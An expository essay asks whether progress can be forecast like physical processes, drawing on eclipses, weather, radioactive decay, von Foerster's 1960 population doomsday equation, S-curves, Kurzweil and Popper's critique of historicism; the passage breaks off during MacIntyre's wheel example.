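# Can the pace of scientific and social progress be forecast like a physical process?

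## What it means to treat progress as a physical process

Forecasting the pace of progress means predicting how fast a technology will improve, when a discovery will arrive, or how a society will change as a result. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into two families. Qualitative methods rely on expert judgement. The best known is Delphi, in which a panel answers questionnaires and works towards a consensus. The RAND Corporation proposed it in the 1950s to forecast the effect of technology on warfare. Quantitative methods extrapolate from patterns in past data, typically by fitting a line or curve to a record of, say, a machine's speed or price and extending it into the future.

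Forecasting progress seems similar to predicting the date of an eclipse, and this has led people to think of progress as something like a physical process. That phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Three claims in one phrase

The strongest reading is that progress follows a deterministic law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the view that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. For progress, this would mean that the state of knowledge and industry in one year, together with some law of growth, determines their state in every later year.

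A more modest reading is that progress is statistically regular. Individual inventions may come at unpredictable times while their total changes steadily, much as the number of deaths in a large country changes little from one ordinary year to the next, although nobody can predict who will die. This reading needs no law about particular inventions, but it assumes many contributions, none large enough to change the total much, and roughly stable conditions.

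Treating progress as a physical process can also mean claiming to understand its mechanism well enough to compute its results. A forecaster with that understanding would have equations relating research spending, the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems to the rate of discovery, and would solve them for a future year. This is a claim about human knowledge, so it could be false even if determinism were true.

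A smooth curve fitted to the price of computer chips is some evidence of a regularity, but the curve alone doesn't support the claim that there is a law or that we understand the mechanism. Physics has clear cases in which scientists had some of these three without the others.

### Eclipses, weather and radioactive decay

All three claims very nearly hold for eclipses. *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* (Espenak and Meeus, 2006) maps all 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. It takes the Moon's position from a theory that expresses lunar motion as a sum of 37,862 periodic terms. It omits the smallest terms, which changes the timing of an eclipse by about a fortieth of a second. Few systems can be predicted this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that such long-range prediction works only for systems that are isolated,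 stationary and recurrent. The solar system qualifies because its motions repeat and it is surrounded by a vast expanse of empty space.

Even with eclipses, astronomers can reliably predict the date a thousand years ahead but not the exact path. The orbits determine when the Moon's shadow will reach the Earth. Where it falls also depends on how far the Earth has turned by then, and the Earth turns unevenly. Tides slow its rotation. Movements in its core and changes in sea level probably disturb it too, and Espenak writes in *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* that nobody can yet predict these fluctuations. Astronomers use ΔT (delta-T) for the accumulated difference, in seconds, between a perfect clock and the Earth's rotation. Every 240 seconds of ΔT shift an eclipse's path by one degree of longitude. Espenak and Meeus extrapolated ΔT for future centuries from its past values, and the standard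 error they give grows from 2.6 degrees in the year 2500 to 7.9 degrees in 3000, or nearly 900 kilometres at the equator.

Weather is a harder case. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, treat them as deterministic, and solve them by computer every day, yet their daily forecasts lose their value within about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 paper by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and halving the error in the starting measurements extends the forecast by only five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect even less. In what came to be called the butterfly effect, the smallest disturbances grow fastest and spread into larger ones,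 so each improvement in the measurements adds less time than the one before. On this account, the forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast looks, has a limit that better instruments cannot extend. In its account of a 2019 study, Penn State put reliable daily forecasts for the middle latitudes at nine to ten days and the limit at about two weeks.

Researchers still argue about that ceiling. Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions from which GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, would best reproduce the weather that followed on dates throughout 2020. These conditions cut errors at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But they used the later weather to find the conditions, so the result shows that such conditions exist for GraphCast, but not whether anyone could find them at the time of the forecast. The same conditions improved a different model's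 forecasts by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

Machine-learning weather models also complicate the idea that good forecasts come from understanding a mechanism in detail. They learn from about 40 years of weather records, without solving the equations of motion, and now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that these models do well partly because their training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. One such model, Pangu-Weather, has versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps, which learned from finer detail, stayed skilful for only 2.0. This suggests that forecasters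 of progress might sometimes foresee the large pattern while ignoring the small events. The comparison is limited, however, because weather models can learn from thousands of broadly similar days, while the history of technology has happened only once.

With radioactive decay, determinism itself gives way. Keith, Faroon and Roney (2013), in *Toxicological Profile for Uranium*, explain that one may be unable to predict which atom will decay at a given moment, but can predict, on average, what fraction of the atoms will decay in any interval. Better instruments would not help with the single atom. As the University of Illinois' *Random Radioactive Decay* (2018) puts the physicists' view, no hidden variables secretly fix the moment, short of a conspiracy by the whole universe. What physicists can measure is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an atom decays given that it has not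 decayed yet. For a given kind of atom this rate is constant, and it yields the familiar half-life formula. If a sample starts with N₀ atoms and has a half-life h, the expected number left after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h).

The curve of radioactive decay is smooth, but *Radioactive Decay* (2013) calls it a deterministic description of a purely probabilistic process. The curve allows fractions of an atom because it gives an average over many imagined samples, not the count in a real one. The average is more reliable for larger samples. Each atom has an even chance of surviving one half-life, so 100 atoms will leave 50, give or take 5, while a trillion will leave half a trillion, give or take half a million, which is one part in a million. This arithmetic depends on the atoms being identical and not affecting one another. Inventions vary greatly in importance and build on earlier ones,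 so a smooth curve of technical progress, where one exists, needs another explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on determinism concludes that, for finite beings like us, determinism and predictability have no logical connection. Weather is hard to predict far ahead even if the laws governing it are deterministic. Radioactive decay is random for each atom, but the decay rate of a large sample is predictable.

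### Law, trend, projection and forecast

The eclipse tables rest on two kinds of regularity. A *law* holds wherever its stated conditions hold. Gravity, for example, kept the Moon in its orbit in 2000 BCE just as it does today. A *trend* is a direction of change observed so far, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. ΔT rose by about a second a year between 1965 and 1980, by 0.63 seconds a year between 1985 and 2000, and by only 0.18 seconds a year over the next five years. Popper accused those who foretell history of mistaking trends for laws.

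A *projection* describes what will follow if a trend or assumption holds, without claiming that it will hold. For example, if ΔT grows from 2010 onwards at its average twentieth-century pace of 0.66 seconds a year, it will reach 93 seconds in 2050. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, and the best ones give a probability or a range. An astronomer might forecast a 90% chance that ΔT will be between 70 and 90 seconds in 2050. If the result is different, a forecaster has to admit the error, while someone who made a projection can reply that the assumption did not hold. Many published curves of progress are made as projections, but readers then treat them as forecasts.

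*Hindcasting* tests a method by forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. Extending the 1965–1980 trend in ΔT in a straight line gives about 75 seconds for 2005, when the measured value was 64.7. A real forecast, from the formula that Espenak and Meeus published in 2006, was also too high. It gives about 75 seconds for 2026, whereas measurements posted in July 2026 by the IERS, the international service that monitors the Earth's rotation, imply about 69. Errors of this size shift an eclipse's predicted path by only a few kilometres, which matters to hardly anyone, but they show that a trend in a purely physical quantity can change even when nobody invents or decides anything.

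The condition about data is easy to break. Vonich and Hakim call their 30-day runs hindcasts, but they used the later weather to help choose the starting point, so the runs don't meet the definition used here. A forecaster who picks the shape of a curve after seeing the outcome makes the same mistake, though it is harder to see.

### Four things people forecast

Arguments about whether progress is predictable often go wrong because the two sides have different kinds of forecast in mind. With batteries, for example, one person may forecast a *rate of improvement*, such as a 10% fall each year in the cost of storing a unit of energy. Another may forecast the *date of a milestone*, such as the year in which an electric car first costs less than a comparable petrol car. A chemist may try to predict the *content of a discovery*, including which materials the winning battery will contain and why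 they work. A government may want to know the *social effects* of cheap batteries on oil exporters, power grids or the layout of cities.

A forecast of a rate can start from nothing more than a series of measurements. A date needs a rate and a threshold as well, and uncertainty grows on the way from one to the other. If a cost falls by a fraction r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor k is

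T = ln k / −ln(1 − r).

A price takes about 13 years to fall to a quarter of its level if it drops 10% a year, 19 years at 7% and 10 years at 13%. An uncertainty of three percentage points either way in the rate therefore makes the date uncertain by a range of nine years. Many milestones are harder to date than a battery price, which people can measure, because there is no agreed threshold for reaching them. For example, people disagree about what would count as a machine that thinks.

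Neither calculation requires knowing what discoveries will be made along the way, and some forecasters regard that as a strength. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1983 that technological progress would reach a "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge was more confident that this would happen than he was about the technical process that would cause it, which he considered unpredictable and unimportant. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can justifiably be so confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Social effects raise a separate difficulty because they depend on laws, prices and habits, and on people who may hear the forecast and act on it.

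### Where the ambition came from

The classic image of total prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who early in the nineteenth century imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. He was more cautious about human affairs. His *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* contrasts physics, where mathematical results have "all the certainty of facts", with the moral sciences, where each step follows from the last only with some probability. Auguste Comte went further than Laplace. He held that human thought passes through a theological and a metaphysical stage before it becomes scientific, and he wanted a science of society, "social physics", to find the laws of this development.

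Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, put the phrase "social physics" in the subtitle of an 1835 book, and Comte, who had used the same phrase, later called his own science sociology instead. Quetelet's social physics relied on counting. He built it around the "average man", who was to a nation what the centre of gravity is to a body, in a line that Today in Science History reproduces. In the records of the French criminal courts from 1826 to 1831, he found the same crimes recurring at the same rate every year. He described this as an account paid "with a terrifying regularity", in the translation given by MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*. Quetelet did not regard the regularity as fate. He wrote in the same passage that society must reduce the account, which makes sense only if the crime rate depends on conditions that people can change.

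Five views of the matter now compete:

- Progress follows fixed laws of growth, so that its future course is in essence already settled.
- Nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and therefore nobody can predict the history that depends on it.
- Human choices shape the outcome, including the choices people make in response to forecasts.
- Trends are not laws, but forecasters can extrapolate them usefully if they measure how far such extrapolations have missed in the past.
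- Skilled people who keep score of their own forecasts can attach usable probabilities to future events, even where there is no curve to extend.

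## The view that progress follows fixed laws of growth

A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, because their collisions average out. People who believe in laws of growth make the same argument about history. When researchers plot long records of population, output or the spread of new products, the same few curves recur despite plagues and the fall of empires. If societies with different religions, governments and tools all follow one curve, their differences seem to cancel out, and the curve looks like a law.

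World population is the best-known example of growth said to follow a fixed law, and economic output is another. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), a short equation fits estimates of world output from 1 CE to 1973 almost perfectly, even though that period includes the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution.

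### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams looked for a fixed law of growth before he had much data. In his 1904 essay *A Law of Acceleration*, reprinted in Yale Union's *In Comparison*, he measured progress by coal. World coal output had roughly doubled each decade from 1840 to 1900, and over the same period the power that people got from each ton had tripled or quadrupled. Adams guessed that progress had doubled more slowly in earlier centuries and concluded that the acceleration was as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics".

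Henry Adams's 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divided history into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam. Adams supposed that the length of each phase in years was the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would last about 17 years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring human thought to its limit in 1921. In this scheme the twentieth century was equivalent to "a straight line to infinity". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the end would come in about 2025, the date Fisher and Severini cite.

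Adams admitted that he had chosen his formula for convenience, and he left the proper one to physicists. A worse fault is that his rule gives different results in different units of time, which a law of nature cannot do. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last 60 months and end in 1905. Counted in centuries, it would last 1.7 centuries and end in about 2073.

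### The population equation of 1960

A much more careful attempt came from the University of Illinois, where the physicist Heinz von Foerster worked in the department of electrical engineering with two colleagues. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the simplest account of a population. If N is the number of individuals and *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate, then

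dN/dt = aN.

If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially. In most species crowding lowers *a*, because individuals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If *a* falls linearly as N rises, the population follows an S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Biologists had found that this curve fit the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes well.

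Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole species is, in effect, a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then protect itself better and live better, so that *a* rises with N. They supposed that

a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The case k = 1 is the easiest to follow. The growth rate is then proportional to the population, and dN/dt = a₀N². It follows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, t₀, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Hence

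N = 1 / (a₀(t₀ − t)).

This is hyperbolic growth. An exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double, but here each doubling takes half the time remaining before t₀, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. For other values of k, the solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant.

The group collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants by least squares, the standard method of minimising the squared errors. The result was

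N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates differed from this curve by about 7% (root mean square) over some 100 generations. The fitted k, 0.990 ± 0.009, was close to its value in the simple case where growth is proportional to population.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the paper's full title gave the day as Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the fitted date had an error of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues were more serious about the date's stability. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These are weak hindcasts, because the team chose the equation after seeing the later data.

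They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in calendar years, but over those years the population on the curve rises from under three billion to infinity. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe even on the estimate they quoted.

### How the equation fared

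As the date approached, the world had a little over eight billion people. The table compares the formula with population totals. The totals for 1960 to 1990 come from a table in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
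| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 11% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | under 1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | more than three times too high |

For three decades, the main complaint about the doomsday curve could only be that its population forecasts were too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. As late as 1987, *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's note "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists among the follow-ups in *Papers on World Population*.

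By then the growth rate had already fallen below the formula's. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, or 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in the mid-1970s and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), and Kremer's totals imply 1.8% a year in the 1980s. So real growth fell behind the formula in the mid-1970s, but earlier, faster growth had put the population above the formula's total, which hid the shortfall for almost twenty years. The totals matched almost perfectly in 1994 because the formula was overtaking the population, so the agreement was closest just before the forecast failed.

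The result was a projection, since the paper's subtitle made it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. The authors did not expect an infinite population, and they titled their 1962 reply to critics "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the literal date and was using it to argue for birth control. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady the way a thermostat holds a temperature. This would have meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was then, according to IBTimes UK, although no one ever set up a worldwide control mechanism.

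### Why growth sped up and then slowed

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that growth rises with population. Kremer, an economist, set out to explain why it would. His model starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The level of technology, A, then grows at a rate proportional to the population, p:

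(dA/dt)/A = gp,

where g is research productivity per person. Kremer combined this with an assumption from Thomas Malthus. With a fixed amount of land, better technology raises income only briefly, because people have more surviving children until income per head is back at its old level. Population therefore keeps pace with technology, and its growth rate is also proportional to its size, as in the equation of 1960.

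Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates reaching back a million years. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in its later growth rate, and each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. Population and its growth rate might rise together for some other reason, so he also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with more land, and hence more people initially, had faster technological change. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism because a worldwide trend over time can't explain differences between isolated societies.

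The model also offers a reason for the slowdown. Technology keeps accelerating in the model, but a population can only grow so fast, so births eventually fall behind and income per head starts to rise. At low incomes this increases population growth, but at higher incomes fertility falls. Kremer cites several explanations, among them that when wages are higher, parents, especially women, lose more income by spending time on children, and that richer families invest more in education. On this account, prosperity is enough to explain why the acceleration ended, without famine or a lack of space. The model did not predict the slowdown, however, because Kremer had already seen it when he wrote and assumed a relationship between income and fertility that would produce it. Other studies do support that relationship.

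The hyperbola was a trend rather than a fixed law, because it held only while extra output led to extra people. That was true for most of history, but then it stopped being true.

Roodman, working for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, asked whether output might still follow the old pattern when population no longer did. He fitted a similar equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks so the model would yield many possible histories instead of one. He had hoped the shocks would make infinite output only a possibility, but it remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047 for this "explosion", with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

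He then tested the model with hindcasts from a series of past dates. If the model were right, the actual values would fall evenly across the range of simulated ones. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulations, and the four most recent values, all since 1990, were low in the simulated range. The Industrial Revolution was too sudden, and recent growth has been too slow and steady, to fit a single law of growth.

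Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate beyond some range because it omits factors that begin to matter there. When he added natural resources to a related model, its economy exploded and then collapsed. He still thinks growth could accelerate again, most plausibly through AI. A colleague's critique, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that under the model, the world economy has an even chance of growing by 30% or more a year by 2043. The colleague prefers models in which new ideas get harder to find. In those models, growth accelerates when more output leads to more people but need not otherwise, which fits the lack of acceleration since 1880.

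Hanson (2000) described economic history as at least three distinct modes of growth, each faster than the last, rather than a single accelerating curve. He thought it reasonable to ask whether a fourth mode might follow, but not to expect an infinite series of them.

### S-curves and their ceilings

Forecasters of particular technologies usually prefer the S-curve of the logistic equation, which levels off instead of growing to infinity. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2009) observes that the equation works fairly well for small communities but fails for the world's long-run population. Supporters of the S-curve have claimed a much better record for products and techniques.

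In their classic 1971 paper, John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric studied 17 cases in which a new product replaced an old one, such as synthetic fibres replacing natural ones and detergent replacing soap. They assumed that the new product's market share, f, grows at a rate proportional to both f and the old product's share, 1 − f. The ratio of the two shares, f/(1 − f), then grows exponentially, so its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line.

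This gives a bold forecasting rule that requires no knowledge of chemistry, prices or consumers. Suppose a product takes ten years to go from 1% of the market to 10%. The ratio of its share to the rest of the market has risen elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. To reach 90% of the market, the ratio has to rise another 81-fold, which takes a little over 18 years at the same exponential rate. The rule is workable because a market share has a known ceiling of 100%, but the forecaster still has to assume that the new product will eventually win the whole market.

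Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist, applied the method in the 1970s to the world's sources of energy, treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors that each rise and are then displaced. The curves fitted a century of data very well. They also projected that coal would fall to a small share of the world's energy early in the twenty-first century, but it still supplies about a quarter. Coal's share departed from the projection because Asian industry grew, much of it fuelled by coal.

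When the ceiling is unknown, the data have to reveal it, and early data can't. The logistic curve is

N(t) = C / (1 + (C/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt)),

where N₀ is the starting value, r the initial growth rate and C the ceiling. Take two technologies that both start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 0.5 a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years since start | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Larger value compared with smaller |
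|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6% higher |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 46% higher |
| 15 | 95 | 644 | almost seven times as high |

How much the ceiling slows growth depends only on the fraction of it already used up. After four years the first technology has used about 7% of its ceiling and the second less than 1%, so both are still growing at nearly the full rate. Measurement errors of a few per cent would hide the difference, and the estimates behind the 1960 population curve scattered by 7%. By the time the curves have clearly separated, a forecast of the ceiling is much less useful. Fits to the early growth of AI capability have the same problem.

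Even after growth visibly slows, a fitted S-curve can put the ceiling too low. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has applied S-curves to everything from car sales to the output of composers, fitted one to internet use in the United States in the mid-2000s, when growth had slackened. The fitted ceiling was well below the level that internet use later reached. More than nine in ten American adults now use the internet. The slowdown was temporary, and smartphones and cheaper connections probably brought many of the remaining non-users online.

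### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

A defender of Modis could answer that a second S-curve began where the first one ended. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made this idea the basis of a general theory, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. As Fisher and Severini describe it, Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that each one leads to a successor with a steeper curve and that the whole "cascade" adds up to steady exponential growth. He modeled the law on the exponential improvement of computer chips, extended it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and extrapolated it forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

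The theory's strength is that it explains how a trend can outlast every technology that contributes to it. A forecaster who watched only one kind of device might see a ceiling approaching and miss the next device. But a chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only if the size of each improvement matches the time it took to arrive. If each new technology has ten times the capacity of the last and arrives ten years after it, performance rises tenfold per decade. If one successor takes twenty years to arrive, progress stops for about a decade. If it arrives on time but has only twice the capacity, growth is slower for that decade, and performance afterwards stays at a fifth of what it would have been unless a later technology makes up the loss. The present technology's curve does not determine when its successor will arrive or how good it will be.

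The regularity must therefore lie in the timing and size of future inventions. Kurzweil treats it as a law of the universe, so critics have accused him of leaving science for something closer to religion. A more modest defence is that many research groups are working on possible successors to current technologies, and one successor is usually ready in time. That would make steady progress likely as long as the research effort and the supply of workable ideas held up.

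The theory is also hard to test. If growth slows, its defenders can say that the next S-curve has yet to begin, and if growth resumes, that it has begun. Neither outcome can refute the theory unless its defenders say in advance how long a pause would count against it.

### Several curves for one past

The 1960 equation shows that a curve can fit past data closely and still reveal little about the future. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette could fit population data up to 2000 with doomsdays of 2030, 2040 and 2050, using a slightly different exponent for each, from 0.88 to 1.14. An online demonstration, *End of the world in 2026?*, gets a reasonably good fit with a doomsday in about 2100. Moving the date and adjusting the exponent have opposite effects on the curve, which nearly cancel over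 the years covered by the data.

Researchers don't agree on how many curves describe population growth, either. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three separate hyperbolic episodes with transitions between them. Yakovenko finds a slower form of growth until about 1700 and hyperbolic growth only from then until about 2000. If the analyst can start a new curve whenever the old one stops fitting, a good fit to each stretch is weak evidence for a single law covering the whole period.

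The 7% figure also depended on the population estimates available in 1960. Compared with the estimates Kremer used, the formula's results are 44% too low for the year 1 and 30% too low for the year 1000. Ancient population figures are partly reconstructions, and Kremer worried that the people who make them may build in their own theory of growth. He judged that any such bias in his main source would work against his model.

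A good fit over a long period can still rule out some theories. Kremer's data strongly reject the hypothesis that population growth was unrelated to population size, and his comparison of isolated societies supports a feedback between people and ideas. But the fit could not show how long that feedback would last. To judge that, a forecaster in 1960 would have done better to study how families behave as they grow richer than to estimate t₀ more precisely.

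Yakovenko has since replaced the predicted infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations projects a peak in the mid-2080s in its medium scenario. Yakovenko's data gave a population of 8.06 billion for 2023, and it has been growing by about 70 million a year. At that pace, it will pass his maximum in 2026, four years before his predicted peak.

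## The view that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that what people know affects what happens to them, and that nobody can know in advance what people will discover. He therefore thought that every long-range forecast of history leaves out the effects of future discoveries. The contraceptive pill is one such discovery. The United States approved the first one in 1960, a few months before von Foerster and his colleagues published their population equation, and they could not have predicted from past population data how new contraceptives would affect family size.

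### Popper's argument in five steps

Popper argued against *historicism*, his name for the belief that social science can predict the course of history by finding its laws or trends. He had a personal reason to dislike it, having briefly been a communist as a young man in Vienna. Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes an interview in which Popper described the reasoning that had trapped him. If science had proved that socialism must come, then anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the violence along the way, and everyone had a duty to help it arrive. Popper dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

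He first published the work as articles in 1944 and 1945, which criticised historicism as a poor method without claiming to refute it. The refutation came in the preface to the book of 1957, in five statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
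4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science of history that would correspond to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

Popper called the second statement the decisive one and thought it convincing in itself. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

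Popper added at once that the argument does not refute every social prediction. An economist can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. This makes the third statement much weaker than it sounds. A demographer can predict fairly well how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years, because those people are already 20. New knowledge affects some predictions far more than others, and Popper's argument gives no way to measure how much.

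The first statement also needs some support from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper pointed out that knowledge has strongly influenced history so far and will very probably continue to do so. The claim that this influence will continue is a modest forecast about history that extends a past pattern. Popper could defend it as a conjecture, but his case against forecasting history depends on it.

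Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second statement is true only by definition, because Popper counts as future knowledge only what people will know later and do not know now. It compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will not know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they do not know. The professor's reason is a truism, and it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future will probably bring discoveries nobody anticipated, but as a lesson from experience, not a result in logic. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Popper's argument, which requires only that unexpected discoveries keep coming.

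A stronger objection, also from Mises Wire, is that even if nobody can know all the important developments ahead, people might know some of them, and the fall of capitalism might be one. A follower of Popper can reply that an unforeseen discovery might rescue capitalism. But that reply works only if some discovery could rescue it, and showing this requires studying capitalism, because the logic of knowledge does not settle the question.

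### What the proof covers

As *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes, Popper accepted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not yet a logical proof. He gave the proof in *The Open Universe*, written by 1962 but not published until 1982, and credited the technique to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

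The proof treats the predictor as a physical thing that needs time to work. Suppose a machine stores every relevant law and its own present state, and must predict its complete state an hour from now. It needs time to set out its starting state and to describe everything it will do during the hour. That includes writing the prediction, so each line it writes adds more to describe. It can't finish before the hour is up, and by then the description is no longer a prediction. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same problem with his autobiography. After a year of writing, he has covered only the first day of his life, so he falls further behind the longer he writes.

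Popper then applied the result to whole societies. Scientists who exchange findings form, in effect, one large predictor, so no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge.

The proof is narrower than this conclusion. It shows only that no predictor can foresee all its own results in full, so a predictor may still foresee some of them. A machine that lists the even numbers can work out that its millionth result will be two million without listing the others first. Such shortcuts don't help predict discoveries, however, because a scientist who uses one to reach a result early has made the discovery early.

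The proof also does not rule out prediction by a forecaster outside the system. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish *external* predictability, where an observer outside the universe who knew its laws and starting state could predict everything in it, from *embedded* predictability, where a person or machine inside the universe could do so. They argue that a deterministic universe has only the external kind. On a small scale, outside observers are common. For example, a teacher can predict in September much of what the pupils will know by June. Humanity as a whole has no such outside observer, and anyone trying to predict exactly what a leading physicist will discover would need most of that physicist's knowledge and would probably make the discovery first.

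The proof also doesn't rule out approximate forecasts. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. An estimate can still be close without being certain. For example, a computer that checks the whole numbers in order and prints every prime can estimate before it starts how many primes it will find below a large number x, because mathematicians have proved that the count is close to x / ln x. For a trillion, the estimate is 36.2 billion and the true count is 37.6 billion, so the computer gets within 4% without knowing which numbers will be prime. Nobody has a comparable theorem about scientific discoveries, so evidence, rather than a proof about self-prediction, has to settle whether their pace is steady enough to forecast.

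Philosophers also dispute whether the proof itself succeeds. Rummens and Cuypers examined the three arguments of an earlier version, which Popper published in 1950, and judged them not fully convincing. They think two of the arguments show only that a physical predictor cannot store enough information about itself or describe its own act of describing. Rummens and Cuypers wanted to know whether prediction would still fail without these limits of capacity. In the remaining argument, Popper used the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results to argue that a computer cannot foresee whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the computer to reject mathematical questions with an error message, which it could predict. They think prediction from inside a system fails for a simpler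 reason, which is that a person or machine may learn of the prediction and do the opposite.

These objections matter less for forecasting progress than they might seem. Real forecasters have limited memory and time, so a proof that depends on such limits still applies to them. But the proof does not rule out most forecasts of progress, because they do not try to describe the forecaster's own future results in full.

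### The invention of the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because anyone able to state the prediction already has the concept. He imagined someone in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody can invent the wheel in the future, because the forecaster has just invented it.

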